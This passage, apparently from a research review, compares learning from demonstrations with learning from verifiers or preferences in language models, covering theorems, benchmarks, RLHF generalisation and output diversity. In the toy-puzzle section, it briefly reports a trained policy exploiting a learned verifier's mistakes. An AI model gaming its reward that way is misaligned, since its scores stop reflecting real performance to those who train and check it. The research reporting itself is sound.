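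Setlur and colleagues divide the prompts into groups and prepare two versions of the expert for each group, the original and a tilted one that gives slightly more weight to traces with a high reward. The original reward applies when the tilted expert produces the data. When the original expert produces it, the reward is reversed, so a trace that earned r now earns H − r and slow solutions are worth more than fast ones. A learner that guesses the wrong version loses reward in either case, and it can't avoid this by always favouring early solutions.

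The two versions differ so little that n traces cannot reliably tell them apart. If Π′ is the resulting family of experts, then for any verifier-free learner there is an expert and a reward for which, with probability at least one in eight, the learner falls short by an amount of order

σ̃ · √( log|Π′| / n )

Here σ̃ is the expert's standard deviation on the median prompt. When σ̃ is a fixed fraction of H, the shortfall is of order H/√n.

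### Why scoring costs only H/n

For the other half of the theorem, Setlur and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm:

1. Sample one trace from the base model for each of n training problems, and label it with its total reward.
2. From a fixed class R of candidate reward functions, keep all those that fit the labels closely.
3. Return the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of the functions that remain.

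The last step is called pessimism. It prevents the policy from exploiting a mistake that only some of the surviving functions make.

The first step is to show that the surviving functions are accurate. With noise-free labels, the counting argument for deterministic experts also applies here, with candidate rewards in place of candidate policies. The survivors are probably wrong on at most a fraction of about log(|R|/δ)/n of the base model's traces, where δ is again the risk of failure. The error on any one trace is at most H, so the average error is of order H·log(|R|/δ)/n. Setlur and colleagues' own proof also allows for noisy labels.

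That figure applies to text from the base model, but the trained policy will write different text. The proof therefore uses a comparison policy that samples from the base model and discards every trace below the threshold. By anti-concentration, at least a share c of the samples survives, so no trace becomes more than 1/c times as likely as before. The average error on the comparison policy's text is then at most 1/c times the average error on the base model's. Every trace the comparison policy writes is also at least as good as the best nearby expert's average.

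In the example, the comparison policy writes only early solutions, each twice as often as the base model did. Because of the pessimistic choice in step 3, the returned policy can fall below the comparison policy by no more than the error in the estimated rewards. Its shortfall from the best expert within κ is therefore at most of order

(1/c) · H · log(|R|/δ) / n

The base model's heterogeneity no longer appears in the formula, but the bound is a thousand times larger when c is 0.001 than when c is near 1. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on this result to study how many samples reinforcement learning needs, and also concludes that a larger c should reduce that number.

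With a token budget H of 4,096 and n = 4,096 training examples, H/√n is 64 and H/n is 1. If H and n both rise to 16,384, the terms become 128 and 1. The gap therefore grows as √H when data and token budget increase together.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which make a large difference at this size. If rewards vary on every prompt as much as the proof allows and the family contains four experts, the appendix's constants give a guaranteed shortfall from copying of about 1.2 points at n = H = 4,096, rather than 64. The upper bound for scoring, with four candidate rewards and c at one half, is about 2.8 before including an unspecified constant and the allowance for δ. So the theorem shows that a gap must eventually open, but does not establish one at 4,096 tokens.

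### What the hard cases look like

The appendix reverses the reward by moving the moment of success from token t to token H − t. This works only if every trace succeeds within the first half of the budget, so the lower bound assumes that they all do. The late solutions in the example above would not qualify. In the hard cases, every trace is therefore correct under both rewards, and a learner that copies the wrong expert still solves every problem, only more slowly than it could have.

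The lower bound is therefore about speed. Setlur and colleagues argue separately that the verifier-based learner also solves more problems. They reason that as the budget grows, the best nearby expert can keep improving only by solving new problems, so a learner whose reward stays within a constant of the expert's must also solve new ones. This argument is informal, and experiments are a better way to settle whether scores improve accuracy.

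The 1/√n term disappears if the reward depends only on correctness. If a correct trace earns one point regardless of length, an expert that keeps only correct traces earns one point every time, so its reward has zero variance. As an example of a model that meets both conditions, the appendix describes a base model that solves a problem quickly on about 60% of attempts and never solves it on the rest. But filtering out the failures produces an expert at a distance of about 0.67 whose reward barely varies, so it is easy to copy even with the bi-level reward.

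The lower bound is also a worst case. Every learner does badly on some expert and some reward, but SFT on a particular dataset need not fall short by H/√n. Because the bound uses a median, it can be small when rewards vary on only a few prompts, and the appendix includes a case in which a verifier-free learner does better than one would expect from the overall variance.

Combining the two bounds requires care because the separation theorem assumes that the base model is anti-concentrated at a budget much shorter than H, but under the reversed reward nothing succeeds before H/2. The upper bound can use the full budget instead, provided the base model is anti-concentrated at that budget under both rewards.

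The upper bound is also restrictive, because it assumes that the true reward belongs to a known, finite class. For a verifier with billions of parameters, log|R| is too large to be useful, as log|Π| was in the imitation bound, so neither bound predicts the performance of a real model.

The base model must also have some chance of success on every prompt. A model that always fails at geometry gets no guarantee, even for its algebra. On each prompt, the best expert's distance also can't exceed (σ/mean)², which is 0.36 in the worked example. Above that limit, the formula for the best expert could assign a negative probability to a trace that earns nothing. In the example, the formula still works up to κ = 1 because even the late solutions earn 20 points. However, the theorem as stated doesn't cover the always-early expert.

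Setlur and colleagues give each learner n examples, which treats an expert trace and a score as equally hard to obtain. This favors copying when the traces are human demonstrations, because a person needs far longer to write a solution than to mark one. But if the traces are filtered from the samples of a base model that is right 20% of the time, a correct trace takes five samples and five checks on average, and the learner that copies it never uses the four failures. A score under the bi-level reward also takes more than one check, because it depends on where the solution first appears. In the appendix, Setlur and colleagues find that point with a binary search, repeatedly halving the part of the trace that could contain it, which takes about 12 checks for 4,096 tokens.

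The filtering example also makes it harder to separate verifier-free from verifier-based learners, since a filter for correct answers is itself a verifier. In their toy experiment, Setlur and colleagues treat SFT on filtered traces as verifier-free and compare it to STaR, a method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. But in their survey of related work, they list STaR among the verifier-based methods.

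The theorem's result depends on whether the learner receives the scores in enough detail. If a developer filtered the worked example more strictly and kept only traces worth 80 points, SFT on those traces would quickly produce a policy that always solves the problem early. The comparison policy in the proof of the upper bound is a filter of exactly this kind. The theorem therefore supports using scores, but it gives no reason to prefer reinforcement learning to SFT on well-chosen samples.

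### What demonstrations can achieve without scores

Later work shows more precisely when learning from demonstrations is slow. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions with many acceptable answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct write-ups, and a model that needs to produce only one doesn't need to learn how often the expert uses each. They assume that the learner knows a limited class of reward functions containing the true one, but not which one it is, and that it never sees a score.

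A demonstration is still informative in that setting. If the expert always gives a correct answer, each demonstration rules out every candidate reward under which that answer would be wrong. Joshi and colleagues construct a learner whose shortfall is of order

√( Δ · log|R| / n ) + log|R| / n

on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The number Δ is the expert's own shortfall from the best achievable reward. An optimal expert has a Δ of zero, which leaves only the fast 1/n term, even though the learner has no access to a verifier.

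This is compatible with the lower bound of Setlur and colleagues, because their experts are not optimal. If the most anyone can earn in the worked example is 80 points, an expert that averages 50 has a Δ of 0.3, and the slow term dominates as n grows. If only correctness counts, the same expert's Δ is zero. So demonstrations are an inefficient source of information mainly when the expert could have done better, and under the bi-level reward, every slow solution could have been better.

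Joshi and colleagues also prove that maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, as ordinary SFT does, can fail in their setting. Foster, Block and Misra's guarantee requires the expert to belong to a manageable policy class, and an expert that chooses freely among millions of correct texts may not belong to one.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that the slow rate is unavoidable for imperfect experts if the model must give a single answer. In its example, there are two possible answers, and the expert picks the right one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the expert's accuracy, a learner has to work out which answer the expert favours, and distinguishing 52% from 48% takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations at worst.

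If the model may give two answers, it can return both and is certain to include the right one. Chakraborty and Ma show that allowing two or more answers helps much more generally, because the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε then grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε², however poor the expert is. Training on demonstrations alone can therefore be efficient, but the scoring counts only the best answer, so in practice a user or a verifier still has to pick it out when the model is used.

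### Failed attempts as training data

The comparison between copying and scoring predates its use for language models. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked the same question for robots and games in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner uses a fixed log of situations, actions and rewards, without making new attempts. It estimates how much reward each action leads to, and can then combine good parts of different runs.

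Kumar and colleagues find no general advantage for either method when the data come from a perfect expert and the starting situations stay the same. They prove a lower bound on error that applies to both methods and show that behaviour cloning nearly attains it. All the error comes from situations missing from the data, and rewards recorded in other situations do not reduce it without further assumptions.

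Offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning if few situations are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes to the door, but it has to be precise at the doorway. With rewards, a learner can identify the many actions that are good enough in the open part of the room, whereas a cloned policy tries to reproduce the ones the expert used. Setlur and colleagues note that this condition is similar to anti-concentration, which requires a reasonable share of good traces. They claim a stronger result than Kumar and colleagues because theirs holds against every verifier-free method, while the earlier paper, they say, compares only upper bounds. That is slightly unfair, since the earlier paper does prove a lower bound for perfect expert data.

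More surprisingly, if the log contains mistakes but covers the situations and actions that matter to the best policy, the error bound for offline reinforcement learning grows as √H, while the bound for cloning an equal amount of expert data grows as H. Discarding the worst runs before cloning does not change the dependence on H, and leaves less data to learn from.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three simulated robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards. Their offline method was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which is designed to underestimate the value of actions that the data do not support. The noisy data included failed attempts by a scripted expert.

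| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The middle column separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. Changing the algorithm raised success by 9 to 32 percentage points, and switching to noisy data added another 40 to 62. A log of only successes contains little information about which actions to avoid. The verifier-based learner of Setlur and colleagues likewise benefits from seeing the base model's failures. The gains from the algorithm alone depended on careful tuning. Without it, CQL on expert data did worse than cloning in two of the three tasks. Even with tuning, CQL scored 79% and cloning 86% when trained on human demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door.

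Unlike the theorem for language models, this work also covers a change in where the learner starts, which can make even a perfect expert's data a poor match for the situations that matter in use. In small grid worlds, cloning did best when starting positions had the same distribution in training and testing, and offline reinforcement learning did much better when the distributions differed. The theory treats each situation as a separate entry in a table, with no generalisation from one to another, but a language model given a new prompt depends almost entirely on generalisation.

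## Testing the proof on a toy puzzle and on mathematics problems

The theorem is too loose to predict what a real model will do with a few thousand tokens, so Setlur and colleagues also ran experiments. They started with a number puzzle, where they could set the base model's heterogeneity, and then used mathematics problems.

### A puzzle with a hidden rule

Each prompt in the puzzle is a list of five numbers from 1 to 10. A hidden rule doubles each number and adds 5, so 3, 1, 7, 2, 6 becomes 11, 7, 19, 9, 17. The model writes H tokens and succeeds if the five transformed numbers appear in a row anywhere in its output. The score is the theorem's bi-level reward, which is higher for earlier success. With a budget of ten tokens, the response 11, 7, 3, 11, 7, 19, 9, 17, 2, 5 completes the sequence at the eighth token and earns 3 points out of a possible 6.

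To build the base model, Setlur and colleagues handwrote a family of simple policies that differ in a number γ, which controls how strongly a policy favours the correct next token once it has begun the sequence. With γ at 1,000, the policy nearly always writes the answer straight away, and with γ at 10 it often takes several attempts. They mixed policies with six values of γ, from 5 to 500, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 200,000 samples from the mixture. They made the base model less heterogeneous by narrowing the range of γ, while keeping its average score roughly constant.

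For SFT, the researchers sampled from the base model on each of n prompts until it produced a correct trace, then trained on those traces. For reinforcement learning, they labelled samples from the base model with their rewards and trained a second GPT-2 XL to predict the reward. They then trained the policy to maximise the predicted reward. Both methods had the same penalty for moving away from the base model.

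Reinforcement learning had no advantage in the amount of data, because it was limited to n correctness checks and finding the token that completes the answer takes about log₂ H checks per trace. With n = 1,024 and H = 64, it would get only about 170 labelled traces, while SFT would get 1,024 correct ones.

With n fixed at 1,024, SFT fell further behind the expert as the budget H grew. Reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert up to a much larger budget, then began to decline. Setlur and colleagues attribute this decline to the verifier, which has to choose among H + 1 possible scores, a harder task at larger budgets. The policy learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. With H fixed at 64, extra data improved both methods, but reinforcement learning improved much faster.

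SFT did better when the base model had low heterogeneity. The theorem explains part of this, since a more uniform expert is easier to copy. Distribution shift also made the verifier less accurate. It scored the base model's own outputs accurately, but it had seen only a narrow range of them, and reinforcement learning moved the policy outside that range. Setlur and colleagues add that the base model may no longer have been anti-concentrated.

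### Search traces against best-of-N

The mathematics experiments used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which were first fine-tuned on MATH. Token budgets ranged from 512 to 8,192 and training sets from 4,096 to 65,536 samples.

The SFT models learned to use their budget for repeated attempts. Setlur and colleagues built each training trace from solutions sampled from the base model, putting a random number of wrong solutions before a correct one. In one example, a farmer has 15 cows and three times as many chickens. The first attempt in the trace gives 3 × 15 as 30, and the second gives 45. At test time, the model wrote a similar series of attempts, and a majority vote among them decided the answer.

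The verifier-based method was best-of-N. A verifier the same size as the policy learned to predict whether the base model's solutions were correct, and at test time it picked one of N solutions. N grew in proportion to the token budget.

Best-of-N used test-time tokens eight times as efficiently as SFT with 16,384 training samples, and used training data six times as efficiently with a budget of 4,096 tokens. When the budget and the data grew together, the accuracy gap grew faster than linearly in log H. Setlur and colleagues interpret this as matching the theorem's √H, but any positive power of H would also grow faster than log H, so the exponent remains uncertain.

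These results are weaker evidence about training than they may appear, because best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and needs the verifier every time someone uses the model. Setlur and colleagues describe it as one step of policy improvement, and chose it because reinforcement learning at the larger budgets would have taken too much compute. It is a reasonable stand-in for the start of reinforcement learning, but it can't show whether a policy trained on scores would do better on new problems without a verifier.

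The stitched traces are also unusual demonstrations. SFT on them raises the probability of the wrong solutions as well as the right ones, and the random number of failures makes the traces vary greatly in length. According to the theorem, this kind of variation is hard to copy. SFT on short, correct solutions might have done better.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared two kinds of demonstration by training small transformers from scratch on Sudoku and CountDown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For each game, one model learned from the full search of a program that explores one line of play at a time and backs up when that line fails. Another model learned only from the correct path. At test time, it made several attempts, and an exact check identified any correct one.

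With equal compute, the model trained on correct paths did better on CountDown, and the model trained on searches did better on Sudoku, where a solution takes many more steps. Best-of-N is therefore not always the better use of test-time compute, even with a perfect verifier. On CountDown, enlarging the model trained on searches did not help, because it was already close to the success rate of the program it was copying.

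### Which problems favour copying

Setlur and colleagues also sorted the MATH problems by how much the base model's reward varied between attempts. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, SFT beat best-of-N on the problems with the least variation but lost on those with the most. More of the problems had high variation, which fits the overall advantage of best-of-N. They conclude that SFT generalises on the low-variation problems but mostly memorises on the high-variation ones.

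That explanation is plausible, but the sorting doesn't separate heterogeneity from difficulty. The reward varies little when a model nearly always solves a problem quickly or almost never solves it. In both cases, picking the best of N samples improves the reward little. The puzzle is a cleaner test of heterogeneity because the base model's average score stayed about the same.

To check anti-concentration, they looked at the rewards of correct solutions and set κ, the permitted distance between the expert and the base model, at 0.5. A solution's reward then has to exceed the mean by about 0.7 standard deviations. About a quarter of correct solutions did so, both on problems the model solved in more than 30% of attempts and on harder ones. In a normal distribution, 24% of samples would be above that point.

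Incorrect solutions earn no reward, so the coefficient c for all samples is roughly a quarter of the model's accuracy. On a problem the model solves in 20% of attempts, c is about 0.05, and the 1/c in the theorem's upper bound multiplies the error by 20. On a problem it solves in 1% of attempts, the factor is 400. The theorem uses the lowest c on any prompt, whereas these measurements average over groups of problems. The measurements therefore support the assumption for typical problems but not for the hardest ones, where a developer would most want the guarantee.

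### A comparison with s1

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had shown that fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations could work well. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. To control the length of its reasoning, they used "budget forcing", which either cuts the reasoning off or adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop. They reported that budget forcing raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition, from 50% to 57%, or by about two questions.

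Setlur and colleagues compared s1 with best-of-N at equal test-time budgets. For best-of-N, they sampled short responses (512 tokens for MATH problems and 1,024 for AIME) and had a trained verifier pick one. Best-of-N did better on both benchmarks.

Parallel sampling alone probably does not explain the result. Muennighoff and colleagues report that budget forcing improves more with extra computation than majority voting, which uses many samples but no verifier. They also suggest combining budget forcing with parallel sampling, because a single line of reasoning eventually fills the model's context. A developer can therefore train on demonstrations and use a verifier to choose among the answers.

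### Newer models and full reinforcement learning

The MATH and s1 experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* repeats the measurements of reward variance and anti-concentration on three small models, including the newer Qwen3-4B. The study sampled 100 solutions to each of 20 problems from two mathematics benchmarks, then varied the token budget relative to the average length of a correct solution.

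Anti-concentration and the variance of the reward were both negligible when the budget was less than about 0.8 times the average solution length, partly because few solutions fit. Anti-concentration peaked at around 1.2 times the average length and stayed high at larger budgets, while the variance levelled off at about 1.5 to 1.8 times. Whether a model meets the theorem's conditions can therefore depend on the budget. In full reinforcement learning on two of the models, accuracy rose sharply as the budget approached the average solution length and levelled off beyond about 1.5 times that length.

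The theory also predicts that SFT does worst when the budget is close to the average solution length, because the correct traces then mix lucky short solutions with ones that barely fit the budget. The experiments did not include SFT, so this prediction is untested.

Qin and colleagues trained the same model with both methods. After the CountDown model had learned from searches, they continued its training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The program that produced the demonstrations solved 57% of its puzzles. After GRPO on the same training puzzles, the model solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, using search strategies that differed from the program's. This supports the claim that training on scores can improve accuracy as well as speed.

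The model trained on correct paths gained less. GRPO made its first attempt much more reliable, but its answers became less diverse, so extra attempts stopped helping. The benefit of reinforcement learning depended on which demonstrations the model had learned from beforehand.

Comparisons on larger models mostly favour reinforcement learning. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter verifier scored 84.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 81.9% for SFT on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model. The gap was wider in mathematics. *SPEAR* (2026) also finds reinforcement learning generally better than SFT in mathematics. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 33.8% after SFT, higher than with any of the three standard reinforcement-learning methods. The paper's explanation is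 that a correct final answer depends more closely on correct reasoning in mathematics than on GPQA.

Demonstrations from a much stronger teacher can reverse the result even in mathematics. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a reasoning model's solutions to 920 past AIME problems. It consistently beat models trained from the same base directly with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of prompts. This is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' theorem, which covers only experts close to the base model. A stronger teacher can demonstrate methods that the base model would almost never produce.

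### Not all variety is harmful

The theorem concerns variation in reward, which here mostly means speed. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) gives some evidence that slow, wandering demonstrations harm SFT. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces learned to explore redundant branches, even though their training loss was lower than with traces from another model. Removing the traces that branched most often improved results by an average of 3.6% on five benchmarks, without any reinforcement learning.

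Variety in method can be useful, however, if reinforcement learning follows. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) chose two equally large sets of correct traces from the same pool, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set, then gave both models the same reinforcement learning on a collection of puzzles. On types of puzzle that were absent from the SFT data but included in the reinforcement learning, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the model trained on varied traces.

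In a separate check on mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, the model trained on the varied traces had slightly lower average accuracy. But it gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 35 of 64 prompts, against 30 for the other model. GRPO needs such a mix to learn, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra mixed prompts explain the later gain. A difference of five prompts is weak evidence for this. The evidence for the gain itself looks stronger, because the gain also appeared when a single model had written all the traces, at 3.4 to 6.2 points averaged over ten mathematics benchmarks.

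## Summarising posts and following instructions: preferences against demonstrations on new kinds of input

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not the quality of a summary, so developers who want better summaries have to ask people. An influential early comparison of preferences and demonstrations used summaries for this reason, and also tested the models on a kind of text they had not been trained to summarise.

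### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. The demonstrations were 123,169 posts with short summaries written by the posters. For the preference data, paid labellers made 64,832 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two summaries of the same post. Training followed the usual RLHF pipeline.

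Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the original posters' own. They preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of the preference-trained model of that size to the original posters' about 65% of the time.

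The researchers also had the Reddit models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. All the models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| No fine-tuning, with example summaries in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
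| SFT and preferences on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, SFT on Reddit did slightly worse than no fine-tuning, while the preference-trained model came close to one trained on news summaries. By Stiennon and colleagues' estimates of how much labellers valued extra text, the additional 48 characters in the preference-trained model's summaries account for roughly 0.2 to 0.4 of its 0.84-point lead over SFT on Reddit. The reference summaries were also weak. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article, and many references left out a key point or added facts that were not in the article.

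Reddit users wrote the demonstrations for free, whereas the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required similar effort on high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford. Their results therefore don't show that an hour spent comparing summaries is more useful than an hour spent writing them.

### One base model, three methods

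Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, looked at distribution shift more systematically. They compared three methods, all starting from Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters:

- SFT on demonstrations.
- RLHF, starting from the SFT model.
- Best-of-16, using the SFT model's responses and the reward model's scores.

For summarisation, the researchers reused the Reddit data and tested the models on Reddit posts and news. For instruction following, they took existing models from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit whose demonstrations came from an OpenAI model. The familiar test set contained new instructions generated the same way as the training data. AlpacaEval, a collection from several public datasets, was a moderate shift from that data. For a harder test, they generated "sequential instructions", which ask for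 several connected steps, for example a history of the Cold War, then its outcome, then its significance today.

GPT-4 compared each response with a reference, and a model's win rate is the share of its responses that GPT-4 preferred. The generalisation gap is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on shifted ones. A model can have a smaller gap than another and still be worse on both kinds of input. For example, one model's win rate might fall from 40% to 30%, a gap of 10 points, while a better model's falls from 60% to 45%, a gap of 15.

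| Test set | Win rates, highest first | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (familiar) | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | |
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| New instructions (familiar) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but most of its lead was already there on familiar inputs. The gap between performance on familiar and new inputs clearly favoured RLHF only on sequential instructions. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, RLHF and best-of-16 also did about 3.5 percentage points better against SFT on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions.

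The result on news depends heavily on GPT-4's judgement. To check that judgement, human labellers rated each model's summaries of 25 articles. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summaries 8%, whereas the labellers preferred each model's summaries 30% of the time. A sample this small can't rule out a real difference, and the human ratings from 2020 did show a difference on news.

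Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, another family of Meta models, this time training on only part of the Reddit data, such as the shorter posts. At the largest model size, best-of-N again ranked first, followed by RLHF and then SFT. But the scores came from another reward model trained on the same labellers' preferences, so they probably favour methods that use a reward model.

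### More data, a different signal, or the model's own text?

RLHF used about 64,000 human comparisons that SFT did not. Its goal was also different, because the comparisons recorded what labellers preferred, while the demonstrations recorded what Reddit users wrote. RLHF also trained the policy on its own responses. Any of these differences could explain its better results. RLHF started from the SFT model, so the experiment compares training on demonstrations alone with training on demonstrations and then on preferences.

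Best-of-16 helps to separate the explanations because it uses the reward model without further training the policy. In summarisation it did better than RLHF, so the improvement there did not require on-policy training. The reward model also lost little accuracy under the shift, agreeing with human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit and 71.6% on news, where people agree less with one another. In instruction following, RLHF did better than best-of-16, possibly because of on-policy training, but Kirk and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

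The experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra data from that of the change in training signal. Doing so would require a model trained on additional demonstrations, written to the labellers' criteria and at similar cost. SFT on only the preferred summaries would also have been informative.

*RLSR* (2025) keeps the data fixed and uses reinforcement learning with a reward derived from the demonstrations. Adding this step after SFT beat SFT alone on two instruction-following benchmarks, for all three models and both training datasets. This is some evidence that part of the benefit of reinforcement learning is available without preference data. The experiments leave open the theoretical question of why a separate reward model should help when the same comparisons could train the policy directly.

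### Fewer different answers

Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF made the model's answers less varied. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries varied in wording and meaning. Per-input diversity is the variety among summaries of the same post, averaged over posts. Across-input diversity is the variety in a collection with one summary from each post. A model that writes a suitable summary for each post, but repeats it every time it is given that post, has low per-input diversity and high across-input diversity.

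These are the scores for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Diversity | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The LLaMA models also lost much of their per-input diversity and some across-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues interpret the across-input loss as "mode collapse", a tendency to write in one style whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 did not show this loss on these measures, so using a reward model does not by itself explain it. The loss is small, however, and the largest OPT model does not show it.

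When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1, per-input diversity fell and the summaries generally got worse, even though a stronger penalty should preserve diversity.

Low diversity may help on unfamiliar inputs because a user usually sees only one answer. Suppose an SFT model writes a good summary on 90% of attempts for a Reddit post but only 60% for a news article. If the reward model scored good summaries highest, a policy that always produced the highest-scoring kind would succeed every time, a gain of 10 percentage points on the post and 40 on the article. If the reward model scored bad summaries of news articles higher, the same policy would fail on every attempt at the article, which is one way preference training can go wrong on new inputs.

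Reduced randomness cannot explain the whole advantage of preference training. Stiennon and colleagues tested their models at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable next token, because this produced better summaries. Each model could then produce only one summary per article, but the preference-trained model still did better on news.

Low diversity is a problem when someone needs several different answers, as in fiction, brainstorming or searching for prompts that make another model misbehave. Best-of-N also gains little if the N attempts are nearly the same. For such uses, Kirk and colleagues suggest SFT may be the better choice.

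### The same test on newer models

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the test of moving from Reddit to news with newer models. They compared SFT with five preference-based methods, including DPO, GRPO with a reward model, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in both earlier studies. This table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to the reference. The preference-based models all had SFT on Reddit first.

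| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| PPO on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6 | 57.3 | 4.3 |
| SFT on a larger model's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 | 12.3 |

On news, the three preference-based methods did about equally well, and all did far better than SFT on Reddit data. Their gaps between Reddit and news differ mainly because of their Reddit results. DPO's gap is large because it improved the model so much on Reddit, while PPO's is negative partly because it made the model worse at summarising Reddit posts.

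SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries did almost as well on news as the preference-based methods, without any preference data. SFT on news summaries from a larger "teacher" model did better still, and a tenth of those summaries worked as well as the full set. SFT on the same teacher's summaries of Reddit posts scored only 44% on news, so the quality of the teacher's writing doesn't fully explain the result. Relevant demonstrations can therefore be more useful than preferences collected on other kinds of input, if the developer knows which kind to expect.

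The advantage of preference-based learning also varies with the model and the task. When OLMo-3-7B was trained on Reddit and tested on news, SFT scored 39%, PPO 42% and GRPO 43%. When Llama learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered cooking questions, SFT scored 60% and DPO 61%. In a safety test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on prompts about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence. Llama gave safe answers only about 40% of the time with either SFT or GRPO. KTO, which learns from labels on single responses, reached 76% when applied to OLMo without SFT first.

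DPO reduced the semantic diversity of Llama's summaries from 0.46 to 0.24, in line with the 2023 results. Training on the teacher's summaries reduced it much further, to 0.07–0.08 with the methods that learn from a fixed dataset. About 10% of the resulting DPO model's summaries followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human references. The teacher used the pattern about as often as this DPO model did.

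SFT can also reduce diversity, depending on who wrote the demonstrations. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 through training and measured semantic diversity on 15 tasks. In the reasoning version, which learned from two teacher models, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4%. In the direct-answer version, whose demonstrations were more varied, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the earlier OLMo 2 lost diversity at every stage, including SFT. Kirk and colleagues' SFT summarisation model learned from thousands of Reddit users, which may be why its summaries were so varied.

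Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, 62% of the loss in Olmo 3 came from removing incorrect programs. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the figure was only 17%, so most of the loss was among correct answers. In story writing, both versions of Olmo 3 beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but their stories were 63% less diverse in meaning.

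Developers can recover some of the diversity lost during RLHF by changing the reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a curiosity bonus to the usual reward. On Reddit summaries, this raised diversity over ordinary RLHF by 17% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 6% for a 7-billion-parameter one, while keeping a good balance between diversity and quality.

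## Why train a reward model at all? An equivalence proof and where it breaks

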